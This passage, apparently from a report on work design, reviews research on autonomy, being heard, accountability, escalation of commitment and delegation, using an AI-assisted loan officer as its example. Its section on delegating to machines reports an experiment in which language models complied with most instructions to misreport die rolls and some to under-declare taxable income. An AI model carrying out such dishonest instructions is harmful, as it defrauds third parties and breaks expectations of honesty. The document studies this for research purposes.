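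Answers on the same questionnaire also tend to correlate more strongly than the things they measure. Someone who likes her job may rate everything about it generously, including her freedom and her sense of responsibility. Hackman and Oldham partly guarded against this by having researchers watch each job for an hour or two and rate it themselves. The researchers' ratings of the five features had a median correlation of 0.65 with the employees' own, which suggests that the employees' ratings at least partly reflected the jobs themselves. But researchers could not observe how responsible employees felt, so that measure relied on the employees' own reports.

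Questionnaires measure imprecisely, which makes correlations look too small, so researchers usually adjust them upwards. This adjustment would raise the correlation between autonomy and felt responsibility from 0.39 to about 0.57. Behson and colleagues left it out because measuring both with the same questionnaire already makes these correlations too large. When they tried the adjustment anyway, their model gave such strange results that they suspected the job ratings overlapped too much to separate.

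The 13 studies varied too little in design for a planned comparison of experiments with surveys. The evidence that autonomy goes with felt responsibility therefore comes almost entirely from asking people about jobs they already had.

### What happens when employers change autonomy

A few field experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In one, reported in 1979, Christopher Orpen randomly assigned clerical employees to enriched or unchanged jobs for six months. The enriched jobs increased satisfaction and motivation and reduced absence, but had little effect on performance. Orpen changed several features of the jobs at once, so his results don't show which effects were due to autonomy.

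Toby Wall and colleagues followed a confectionery factory that let groups of workers organise their own production, and published the results in 1986. The workers became more satisfied with the work itself, but their motivation and performance did not reliably change. The company saved money because it needed fewer supervisors.

Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran the most informative experiment with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan. Their study, published in 2021, covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts who bought everyday supplies for public offices. Some officers were given more authority over purchases, while the officials who monitored them had less. This cut the prices the officers paid by 9 per cent without lowering quality.

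This gave officers real control over decisions and changed how they acted, but the change may have had nothing to do with feeling responsible. The effect was larger where the monitoring official tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. An officer who no longer has to wait for a slow approval can get a better price without feeling any more responsible for the purchase.

Giving machine operators more control also improved results in a way that does not require them to feel responsible. In 1990, Wall and colleagues reported that when operators of computer-controlled machines began to deal with faults themselves instead of calling a specialist, the least predictable machines stood idle for less time. Operators who deal with faults can act at once and learn what causes them, and both would reduce idle time even if the operators cared no more than before.

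These experiments give employers a good reason to let informed people decide, but they don't add to the survey evidence on whether control makes employees feel responsible. The bank could run a stronger test by letting half its officers, chosen at random, approve disputed loans on their own authority. All the officers would have the same files and information, and the bank would record how responsible they felt and how carefully they checked the loans.

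### Feeling that the work is one's own

Control is only one way people come to think of work as theirs. In 2001, Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks proposed a theory of psychological ownership with three routes: controlling something, knowing it closely and investing oneself in it. People can feel that a project is theirs even if they have no legal claim to it.

The three routes can occur separately at the bank. An officer who may approve a loan after a glance at the summary has control but knows little about the file. A colleague who has spent a week with the applicant's accounts knows the case well, even if a committee makes the decision. Someone who designed the bank's hardship scheme has put her own ideas and effort into it, and may still think of it as hers after another department takes it over. An officer who receives an assessment drafted by an AI system may have less control,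 know less about the case and put less of their own thought and effort into it.

If the theory is right, people who lose control over decisions may still feel that the work is their own, as long as they still know it well and put something of themselves into it.

Pierce and colleagues expected people who regard a project as theirs to feel responsible for it and look after it, but thought they might also refuse to share it or resist changes that others propose. An officer who thinks of an application as hers might defend her assessment against a colleague's correct objection. Surveys have linked psychological ownership more consistently to satisfaction and commitment than to what people do, so an employer can't assume that it will lead to more careful checking.

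### Feeling responsible for changing things

Elizabeth Morrison and Corey Phelps came closer to measuring conduct in a 1999 study of 275 white-collar employees from different organisations. They studied taking charge, by which they meant voluntary efforts to improve how work is done. The employees reported how far they felt personally obliged to bring about improvements, and their co-workers reported how often they took charge. Using two sources avoids much of the problem of relying on the same person for both measures.

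Employees who felt more responsible for change took charge more often, as did those who were more confident in their abilities and those who thought top management was open to suggestions. The last finding matters here because believing that managers will listen is a form of perceived influence. Someone may propose a better procedure because she feels obliged to, because she thinks the proposal has a chance, or both. Whether being heard is enough when others make the decision is a separate question.

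The study was still correlational, so taking charge may have produced the feeling of responsibility. An employee who has already improved several procedures, for example, may come to see improvement as her job. The study also measured responsibility for changing how work is done, not for results. A loan officer may feel obliged to get the bank's debt records corrected without feeling responsible for a loan that was wrongly refused last month. But for an employer who wants staff to report faults in an AI system, the obligation to improve things may matter more.

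### Should managers answer only for what they control?

Accountants have long asked whether an employer should hold people accountable for things they do not control. The traditional answer is the controllability principle, which holds that a firm should judge managers only on what they control. It resembles the Control Principle in moral philosophy, but its usual defence is practical. According to the literature described in Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior*, judging managers on results they control less reduces their motivation and causes stress.

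A bank branch manager's share of bad loans might rise by four percentage points in a year when the town's main factory closes. Under the controllability principle, the bank should remove the closure's effect from her results before deciding on her bonus, because she could not control it.

Firms often depart from the principle, sometimes for good reasons. One is that a number can help a firm judge a manager's work even if she has no control over that number. Bengt Holmström made this argument precise in 1979, in a theory of contracts between employers and people whose effort they cannot observe. Suppose bad loans rose by three points in similar branches that suffered similar closures. Our manager has no influence over those branches, but their results suggest that only about one of her four points is due to something particular to her branch. A bank that looked only at what she controls would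 lose that information.

Firms may also want managers to respond to events they did not cause. The branch manager could not keep the factory open, but she could have heard the rumours, stopped making large loans to its workers and called borrowers early to rearrange their payments. If the bank excuses every loss connected with the closure, she has less reason to do any of this. It also takes time to work out how much of a loss she could have prevented, and the answer is open to argument. A manager who expects that argument has a reason to spend time preparing excuses.

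Employers may also set shared targets for results that no single department controls. A bank, for example, may judge its lending and data departments on the same error rate to encourage them to help each other. This can work, but it can also leave each department waiting for the other to act.

There is less evidence about how managers react. In *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance*, Fischer, Burkert and Schäffer (2011) noted that theorists understood the arguments on both sides well but had few data on managers' perceptions and performance. In *The Application of the Controllability Principle and Managers Responses*, Fischer used interviews with 12 managers and a survey of 432 to show that applying the principle affected role stress (the strain of unclear or conflicting expectations) and role orientation (how people understand the scope of their job). Both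 were related to managers' performance.

These two effects could work against each other. A manager who answers only for what she controls knows what the bank expects of her, which should reduce stress. She may also define her job more narrowly and ignore a problem that falls just outside it. Goizueta Business School describes a survey whose researchers argue that a lack of controllability can also have positive effects. That survey also had 432 managers and shared an author with the earlier work, so it probably used the same data and should not count as independent support.

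A one-time survey of managers has the same weakness as the research on autonomy. Firms may apply the principle more strictly to managers whose jobs are already clear and easy to measure, and those managers would report less stress anyway.

The bank can still use Holmström's argument to decide what its loan officers should answer for. If the software discards whatever an officer enters, the bank can't tell how carefully she worked from the number of wrongful refusals on her files, and it would learn nothing by penalising her for them. If she can open the debt records and report a mismatch, her failure to report an obvious one is evidence of carelessness, even when somebody else makes the final decision. The bank could then reasonably hold her accountable for the check without holding her accountable for the refusal.

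## Is being heard enough, or must people be able to change the decision?

A loan officer who can report a problem with a file but can't approve the loan has a say in the decision but no power over it. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker drew this distinction in their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, which compared ways of settling legal disputes. People control the process if they can choose the evidence and arguments that go into a decision, and they control the decision if they can determine or block the result. In a trial, each side largely decides what to present, but the judge or jury decides who wins. In mediation, both sides control the decision because either can refuse to settle.

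At work, control over the process usually means voice. The loan officer has voice if she can send the credit committee a note before it decides, and decision control if the committee can't refuse the loan without her signature.

In Thibaut and Walker's experiments, people thought a trial was fairer when the two sides presented their own evidence than when the court investigated, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker believed people valued control over the process mainly because it gave them a chance to influence the verdict. If that were the whole explanation, people would not value having a say when it could not change the decision.

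### A say that comes too late

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set students a target for how much work to do. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter settled on the target, so they could hope to change it. Others gave their opinion after hearing the target, when they could no longer change it. The rest had no chance to comment.

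Students who spoke before the target was set rated the procedure as fairest, followed by those who spoke too late to change it and then those who could not comment. Speaking therefore made the procedure seem fairer even when it could not change the target, though by less than when it might have. The students' sense of how much control they had explained some of the benefit of speaking, but not all of it.

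Psychologists call this kind of result the fair-process effect. People accept a decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair, and having a say helps make it seem fair. In their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, Lind and Tom Tyler had already proposed a reason that does not depend on influence. When someone in authority listens, people take it as a sign that they are respected members of the group. The loan officer might value a serious hearing from the committee for that reason, even if she expects to lose.

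Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report earlier findings that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result itself seems fair, while their view of the institution depends more on the procedure. An officer whose advice the committee rejects may therefore still trust the committee but think it made a bad decision. The students in the 1990 experiment had little to lose, because the target applied only to a short laboratory task.

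### When being ignored makes things worse

Having a say can also leave people less satisfied. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Robert Folger, people worked for a manager who divided the pay over several rounds. Some could tell the manager what they thought was fair, and others could not. When the pay stayed unfairly low, those who had spoken up tended to be less satisfied than those who couldn't. Folger and his colleagues later called this the frustration effect.

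This experiment and the one from 1990 both gave people a say that changed nothing, but differences between them can explain why their results seem to conflict. The students who commented too late spoke only once, and the experimenter gained nothing by ignoring them. Folger's workers saw the same unfair pay come back round after round. Those who had told the manager several times that it was unfair couldn't suppose he didn't know, as those who had never been asked could.

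Later work suggests two more conditions: other people confirm the complaint, and the person who asks for opinions profits from ignoring them, which makes the consultation look insincere. In a 1979 experiment by Folger and colleagues, voice stopped helping when participants learned that a fellow worker also considered the pay unfair. A bank can probably avoid the frustration effect if it asks its officers about a new lending rule once and explains why it disagrees with them. The risk is much greater if it asks every quarter, never changes anything and pays its directors a bonus for keeping the rule.

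The frustration effect limits what an employer can gain by consulting people about a decision it has already made. The consultation may work as long as people believe they can influence the decision, but they usually find out eventually that they can't. Offering choices that have no effect in the oversight of AI systems carries a similar risk.

### The pyjama factory

The best-known experiment on participation at work seems to show much larger benefits. Lester Coch and John French ran it in 1947 at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia, and published it in 1948. The factory often changed how its workers did their jobs, and they responded by complaining, producing less and resigning. Coch and French wanted to know whether workers would accept changes more readily if they helped to plan them.

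Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, describe how managers changed each group's job and piece rate, the pay for each item. They told the control group that competition made the changes necessary, and let its members ask questions. Another group chose representatives to help design the new job and set the rate. In the two smallest groups, everybody took part. The table combines this account with the results that Coch and French reported. Its figure for the control group's output comes from a blog post, Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019).

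| Group | Workers | Part in planning the change | Output afterwards | Resignations in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 18 | None, but could ask questions | Fell to about two-thirds for 30 days | 3 |
| Representatives | 13 | Through chosen members | Recovered in about two weeks | 0 |
| Everyone took part | 8 and 7 | Direct | Recovered within days, then rose about 14 per cent above the old level | 0 |

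The results fall in the order one would expect if a greater part in the decision made people work better. Managers broke up the control group after 32 days, and two and a half months later they brought 13 of its members back together for another change of job. This time everyone took part in the planning, and the group soon reached the required output. That makes it less likely that the control group did badly the first time only because of who was in it.

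The groups differed in more than their part in the planning. The control group pressed pyjamas, while the representatives' group folded them. According to Desmond and Wilson, the pressers already had a reputation for solidarity against management. Kurt Lewin, the psychologist who had overseen the factory's research until his death early that year, had described how they held their output to 50 units a day and turned on a member who made more. After the group split up, her output rose to 92. A group like that might have resisted any change to its pay.

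The participating groups also heard a better argument than the control group. Managers showed them two similar garments and said that the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. The control group heard only about competition in general terms. Workers who understand why a change is necessary may cooperate more even if they have no part in planning it. Desmond and Wilson doubt that the comparison was representative, because overall consumer prices rose by 17 per cent between June 1946 and March 1947. That figure does not show how pyjama prices changed, but a union official could have asked managers about them.

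Whether the union knew about the experiment is disputed. The workers had voted to join the International Ladies Garment Workers Union in 1946, partly so that it would negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, a senior union official, later wrote that the union had not known of the experiment. Walter Bennis, a psychologist who defended the research, claimed that the union had fully supported it. Some workers walked out at about this time. Gomberg linked the walkout to anger over the experiments, while the factory's owner, Alfred Marrow, called it a protest against a local union official.

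It is also unclear how much the workers could decide. In *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (2017), Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen concluded that workers in the factory's earlier experiments could discuss how to become more efficient, but that management and the researchers had already chosen efficiency as the goal. Similarly, workers in the 1947 experiment helped to design the new job and set its rate, but Desmond and Wilson found no sign that managers would have changed their aims if a group had wanted a lower target.

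Management also limited what workers could raise. Employees may have real influence over every question on the agenda but none over issues that are left off it. The joint committee that the factory set up in 1943 could not at first discuss wages or hours, though it later gave its views on wages, overtime and holidays. When its worker members asked for a minute of silent prayer each day for people in the armed forces, management agreed to five minutes once a week.

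### Weaker results and a dispute settled by experiment

French tried again in Norway with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås. In their 1960 study, nine groups of four workers in a shoe factory switched to making new products, and five of the groups took part in some of the decisions about the change. Output did not differ between these five groups and the other four. Workers who took part had somewhat better attitudes, mainly if they thought it was proper for people in their position to make such decisions.

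The Norwegian workers had less say over matters that affected output, which may explain why output did not rise. Many were also used to dealing with management through their union. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which conditions participation needs, but the Norwegian result is a good reason not to expect a 14 per cent gain elsewhere. Desmond and Wilson suggest that the Norwegian experiment may have received less attention because it was less successful.

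Letting people help set their targets produced similarly mixed results, and by the 1980s two researchers had taken opposite sides. Gary Latham argued that people work just as hard for a target they are assigned as for one they helped set. Miriam Erez argued that people accept a target more fully after discussing it in a group, and that this acceptance improves their work. Both had experiments to support their view. According to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from SIOP, an American society of workplace psychologists, the two agreed to design experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

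Their joint paper of 1988 traced most of the disagreement to how the experimenters had assigned the targets. Latham's experimenters had explained the reason for the target and sounded confident that people could reach it, while Erez's had just announced it. In new experiments comparing the two approaches directly, people who were given a reason for their target did about as well as those who had helped to set one, and people who were only told the target did worse.

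Comparing participation with a curt order therefore makes participation look more powerful than it is. Coch and French's study may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because their control group received a weaker explanation. Some of the apparent benefit of influence may come from a good explanation, which a manager can give without sharing any power.

In a later study with Dawn Winters, published in 1994, Latham and Locke found that taking part did improve performance when people discussed how to do the task, because they came up with better methods. The benefit came from knowledge, and the same may be true of the machine operators in Wall's research who began to deal with faults themselves.

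### Fair, committed and responsible

In 1995, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza reported an experiment with existing management teams. They examined separately whether the team's leader considered what members said and whether members influenced the final decision. Both affected how fair members thought the procedure was, as well as their commitment to the decision, attachment to the team and trust in its leader.

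Perceived fairness explained only some of these effects. Members who thought the procedure equally fair still differed in commitment, depending on how much influence they had or consideration they received. One possible reason is that members who influence a decision tend to get one closer to what they wanted. They may support it because they like it, whether or not they value having had influence.

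Commitment to a decision means accepting it and intending to help carry it out. This is different from believing the procedure was fair, and neither is the same as feeling responsible for the decision. Suppose the credit committee asks loan officers about a new minimum income for borrowers, then sets it higher than they wanted. The loan officer may consider the consultation fair and apply the rule conscientiously. If the rule turns out to have excluded many people who would have repaid, she may still hold the committee responsible.

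People can also feel responsible for a decision they think was made unfairly. If the committee splits evenly and asks the officer for a deciding vote without giving her time to read the proposal, she may consider the procedure unfair and have little enthusiasm for the rule. She could still feel responsible for the people it excludes, because her vote passed it.

None of the experiments in this section measured how responsible people felt for the decision. Lind and colleagues measured fairness, Folger measured satisfaction and fairness, and Korsgaard and colleagues measured fairness, commitment, attachment and trust. Latham and Erez studied performance and commitment to targets, and Coch and French mainly recorded output, resignations and conflict. Workers who produce more after helping to plan a job may feel responsible for it, but they may also have a better plan, a rate they prefer or less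 reason to be angry.

In the two closest experiments, Jaquiery and El Zein's voters felt less responsible when the rest of their group outvoted them, and Gural's students felt more responsible when their action would have made a difference. Both results suggest that how responsible people feel depends on the effect they think they had, and that a chance to take part may not be enough. Neither experiment compared people who had a say with people who had none, so it is still unclear how having a say affects people's sense of responsibility.

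Being heard may affect people's sense of responsibility differently from their sense of fairness. If people value being heard because it shows respect, being heard can improve their opinion of the committee without making the committee's decision feel like theirs. An officer who warned the committee about a mistaken debt and lost the argument may feel less responsible for the refusal than a colleague who never saw the file, because she did what she could to prevent it.

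If she noticed the mistake and kept quiet, the chance to speak could have the opposite effect. If she believes the committee would have listened, she can imagine having sent the note and the applicant getting the loan. If the committee had ignored three such notes from her before, her silence would be much easier to excuse.

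## What do people do when they expect to be held responsible?

A loan officer who expects to answer for refusing a loan has a good reason to check the file. She also has a reason to insist that the refusal was right after evidence turns up against it, or to get a colleague to sign in her place. Researchers have found people reacting in each of these ways, and the circumstances partly explain which way people react.

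### When an audience makes people careful

People often do better at a task when they have more control over it. Burger (1987), in *Increased performance with increased personal control*, attributed this to self-presentation. He concluded that people with more control often care more about making a good impression, which may lead them to perform better. He thought they may also feel more responsible for the results and worry more about what others will think of them afterwards.

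Feeling responsible and wanting to look good can both lead people to work carefully, but wanting to look good may not be enough when nobody is looking. An officer who feels responsible for a refusal would open the debt record even if the bank could never find out. One who mainly wants to look competent would open it if the software logs which records she reads, but might not otherwise. If Burger is right, an employer who gives staff more say but never looks at their decisions loses part of the benefit.

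An audience does not always improve people's thinking, however. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of earlier experiments, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, don't know what the audience thinks, and expect it to judge how they decided more than how things turned out. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer and has a legitimate reason to ask.

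Philip Tetlock had tested the effect of the audience's views in 1983. He asked people for their opinions on issues such as capital punishment and told some of them they would have to justify their answers to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they did not know. People who knew the listener's politics moved their stated opinions towards the listener's. Those who did not know considered more sides of the issue, presumably because they could not tell which objections they would have to answer.

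In another experiment from the same year, Tetlock had people read the evidence in a criminal case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. People who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. So did people who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, since they had already formed an impression. People who knew this from the start did not make the mistake.

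The third condition has to do with luck. If a bank judges a loan officer by how many of her loans go bad, she can do everything right and still look careless, so she learns little about what to do differently. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported that people made better judgements when they expected to explain how they had reached them, but not when they expected someone to check only the results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that favour judging the process and describes what they leave out. One danger is that people will produce signs of a good process just to satisfy the reviewer. If the software logs which records an officer opens, she can open the debt record and close it two seconds later without reading it.

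### When it makes them worse

Thinking harder can make predictions worse if people think about the wrong things. In 1989, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from useful facts, such as how many hours a student worked each week, mixed with irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts made everyone's predictions less accurate, especially among people who had to justify their predictions. Those people seem to have tried to use everything they were given. Similarly, an officer who expects an audit might give weight to a trivial detail in the file because ignoring it would be hard to explain.

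Other people give the audience what it wants. Richard Klimoski and Lawrence Inks found in 1990 that people who expected to discuss a worker's rating with him face to face moved it towards his opinion of himself. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about the text of an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to stress the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable. These were professionals doing something close to their normal work, so the problem is not confined to students who want to please an experimenter.

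Hall and colleagues (2015) review research on how accountable people feel and list further drawbacks, including wasted resources and more stereotyping of older people. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) find that simple explanations of when accountability helps are inadequate, and propose a framework of several factors to predict when it reduces bias, does nothing or makes matters worse.

The bank's ordinary arrangements meet none of Lerner and Tetlock's three main conditions. The officer knows what the system recommends, and probably knows that her managers bought it because they wanted staff to follow it. If anyone asks her about the refusal, it will be because the applicant complained, so the inquiry will start from a bad result and come weeks after she decided. Holding her accountable in this way is more likely to teach her to agree with the system than to check it. The bank could do better by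 telling officers in advance that someone with no stake in the system's success will pick a few files each month, including ones that went well, and ask how the officers made those decisions.

This may also help explain why participants in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment did not check applications more thoroughly when told that the decision was their responsibility. People can't tell from such a reminder who will ask about the decision or what that person will want to know.

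### Defending a decision already made

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more money into a failing project that one chose oneself. In the experiment, 240 business students played a company's financial officer. As Bazerman (1984) describes the design, students in the high-responsibility condition chose which of two divisions would get money for research and development, then learned whether that division had done well or badly over the following years. In the low-responsibility condition, another officer had already made the first choice, and the students learned only how it had turned out. Everyone then split another $20 million between the two divisions.

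Students who had chosen a division themselves and seen it fail gave it about 13 million dollars on average. Students in the other three groups gave between roughly 8 and 9.5 million to the division that had received the earlier money. Neither failure nor having made the first choice made much difference alone, but students gave much more when they had made the choice and it had failed.

Staw thought that people invest more to show themselves and others that they were right in the first place, which is close to the dissonance account of why choosing changes attitudes. Part of the effect could also arise because people who pick a division presumably think it has better prospects, and may reasonably see a few bad years as a temporary setback. But that belief should also have led students to invest noticeably more in a successful division when they had chosen it themselves, and it did not.

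"Responsibility" in this experiment means having made the earlier choice. Staw's comparison shows what people did after choosing. They presumably also felt more responsible, but the amounts of money do not measure that feeling.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which people choose a division and see it fail, and observed no escalation. People who believed that outside forces largely determine what happens to them gave the failing division less money, while those who believed they control what happens to them gave each division about the same amount. If a strong sense of control made people escalate, the second group should have escalated the most.

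A larger attempt by Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, also failed. Their 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw in a preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers set out their plan in advance.

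However, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) combined several decades of research in a meta-analysis and found support for a link between making the first decision and putting more into a failing project. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior*, a 1996 study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both increase escalation, but that it can occur without either. Journals favour positive results, which biases meta-analyses too, so the failed replications deserve more weight than their number suggests. People probably do escalate to defend their own decisions, but less reliably than one would expect from Staw's 13 million dollars.

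Real cases are even harder to interpret. Sleesman and colleagues mention the American government's support for the insurer AIG, which began at 85 billion dollars and grew to 172 billion despite serious doubts about repayment. Officials may have been defending their first decision, but they may also have judged that letting AIG fail at that point would cost more than another 87 billion.

### Can an employer prevent it?

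If people escalate to defend their own choices, someone who did not make the choice should find it easier to stop. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the first decision and the follow-up to different people. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) repeated and extended Staw's experiment and found mixed results for the same remedy.

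Another remedy is to judge people on how they decide. In *Deescalation strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of reducing commitment to a losing course and reported that this was among those that worked. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not reproduce the effects. They then ran a second experiment that put more pressure on participants to account for themselves, but the replication still counts as a failure. Judging people on how they decide may improve their thinking before they commit but do little to change their minds afterwards, which would fit what Lerner and Tetlock say about timing.

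When the loan applicant complains, the bank has to decide who reopens her file. The original officer knows the case but would have to admit to confirming a refusal without opening the debt record. A colleague has no earlier decision to defend and can check the record in a few minutes. Because the check is so quick, the bank should give it to a colleague even if escalation turns out to be a weak effect. For a complicated business loan, a colleague might need days to learn what the first officer already knows, and the evidence is too weak to say that the review would be worth that time.

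### Passing the decision to someone else

An officer can avoid having to defend a decision by letting someone else make it. *Passing the Buck*, a 2016 paper by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham, reports that people were more likely to hand over a choice when it affected somebody else than when it affected only themselves, especially if all the options were unattractive. They did this largely to avoid responsibility and blame, so they needed someone with the authority to take responsibility, and that person's expertise mattered less.

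That last finding helps distinguish avoiding blame from good judgment. An officer who sends a difficult file to the credit committee may be right to do so, because the committee has seen more such cases. If she sends it to a manager who has never read a debt record but whose signature will protect her, she is probably trying to avoid blame. An AI system has no authority to take responsibility in this sense, although an official may still use its recommendation to avoid blame.

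People blame someone less for a decision if she passed it on to someone else. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), using a game played for real money in groups of four. The first player could give everyone five points, or give herself and a second player nine points each and the other two players one each. She could also let the second player choose between these two divisions. Afterwards, one of the two players with no say could pay a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

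The first player received most of the punishment when she chose the unequal division herself, but most of it fell on the second player when she let him choose and he picked the same division. She escaped much of the punishment even though she could easily guess his choice, since he stood to gain as much from it as she did. First players delegated far more often when the others could punish them than when punishment was impossible.

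Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people assign responsibility according to how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose that, before anyone acts, an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of the unequal division. If the first player chooses it, she raises that chance to 100 per cent. If she delegates to someone whom the observer expects to choose it 70 per cent of the time, she raises the chance by only 20 points, and the second player adds the other 30 by choosing it. This measure explained the punishments better than the players' dislike of unequal results did. It also suggests that a first player who delegates would deserve all the blame if the observer were certain that the second player would choose the unequal division, because delegating would then raise the probability to 100 per cent.

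The punishments measure blame and the choice to delegate is behavior, so neither shows whether the first player privately felt less responsible. She may have known what she was doing and delegated because it was cheaper.

People also consider the result they want when choosing whom to delegate to. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. People who delegated this decision tended to pick those who would give the least. Donations fell, and the people who delegated got a selfish result without making the selfish choice themselves.

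Delegation doesn't always have this effect. In the paper's own experiment, people who delegated to artificial agents were more generous. They played a game in which everyone risks a loss if the group gives too little. One possible reason is that someone who instructs an agent in advance has to think about the whole game and can't get angry at a selfish partner halfway through and stop giving. Selfish delegators in this game also put themselves at risk, because they share any loss if the group fails.

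### Asking a machine to cheat

People can give a machine an instruction without saying exactly what they want it to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them more willing to cheat. In the study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and were paid one cent for every point they reported. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

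One group reported the rolls themselves, while three others had a simple computer program do it. The first of these three wrote rules for which number the program should report for each roll. The second chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, and the third turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment with 801 people, participants in the three delegation groups could choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The percentages were almost the same in both experiments.

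| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest | What counted as honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | Reporting every roll correctly |
| By writing rules | about 75% | Telling the program to report every roll correctly |
| By choosing examples | about 50% | One of three sets |
| By setting a goal | about 15% | One of seven settings |

Köbis and colleagues explain the low figures for examples and goals by people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which makes it harder to cheat when the lie is obvious. Someone who has to write "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't easily avoid seeing that she is lying, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out the lie. This doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who had to write the rules, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps writing a false rule once is easier than making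 false reports repeatedly.

The 15 per cent figure should be interpreted with some care because the tasks offered different numbers of ways to be honest. A person who set the dial at random would have chosen the only honest setting about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may have picked the middle because it seemed a sensible compromise between accuracy and profit, without thinking of it as fraud. The results held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial and when they looked at the size of the reported rolls. These checks do not fully remove the problem, because random settings would also have inflated the rolls. The drop from 95 to 75 per cent is smaller but easier to interpret, because people in both groups had to state any false numbers themselves.

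How people give an instruction also seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two agents. In a later version, the task was to report income subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross. People wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average and the human agent 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically reliable difference.

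The agents differed much more. People told to cheat as much as possible complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although they could earn money by doing so. The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied about 95 per cent of the time with the die rolls and 60 per cent with the tax. These models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. But a person given a task may feel responsible and refuse, while a machine provides no such check unless its makers or users build one in. The most effective safeguard in these experiments was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instruction.

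The fall in honesty does not necessarily mean that people felt less responsible. The researchers asked participants at the end how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear way to interpret the answers about moral feelings. People who turned the dial may have felt less responsible for the false reports, felt just as responsible but thought the reports were not very bad, or not thought about it at all. Nobody could punish them, and nobody asked them to justify what they had done, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people would behave if they expected to be held accountable. They do show that conduct can change a great deal with the form of an instruction, even though the person giving it controls the result in every case.

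### Influence that people do not want

After doing the task themselves and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74 per cent of people in these experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future. However, little was at stake and none of the options was painful. People may feel differently about a decision that will keep troubling them whatever they choose.

For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar interviewed American and French parents whose infants had died after the withdrawal of life support. The American parents generally had to make the decision themselves, while in France doctors generally made it unless the parents objected. The American parents expressed more distress over the decision, including guilt and doubt about whether they had done the right thing.

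The two countries differ in many ways besides who decides, so Botti and colleagues also ran experiments in which people imagined being the parents. Those who had to make the decision themselves felt worse than those whose doctors made the same decision, and the researchers attributed this to the sense of having personally caused the death. But people also resented having the choice taken away.

These results support the claim that influence makes people feel responsible, since the parents who had the most influence seem to have felt the most guilt. But they count against the claim that people who feel responsible will be willing to accept accountability, because guilt gives a parent reason to wish somebody else had made the decision. Steffel and colleagues found people acting on a milder form of this wish when they passed choices between unattractive options to someone else. Neither study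 offered people a formal chance to accept or decline accountability, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, people who did not want their influence over a decision may not accept responsibility for it, however strongly they feel responsible.

The distinction matters for the loan officer because her employer may have given her the final say without asking whether she wanted it. Suppose the system recommends refusing a man who will lose his house without the loan, and the file leaves real doubt about whether he can repay. If she approves the loan and he defaults, the bank will ask why she went against the system. If she confirms the refusal, she has to live with the result, but she can tell herself and the bank that the system made the decision. The more responsible she expects to feel, the more attractive confirming the refusal may be.

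## Does working with AI weaken the feeling of responsibility?

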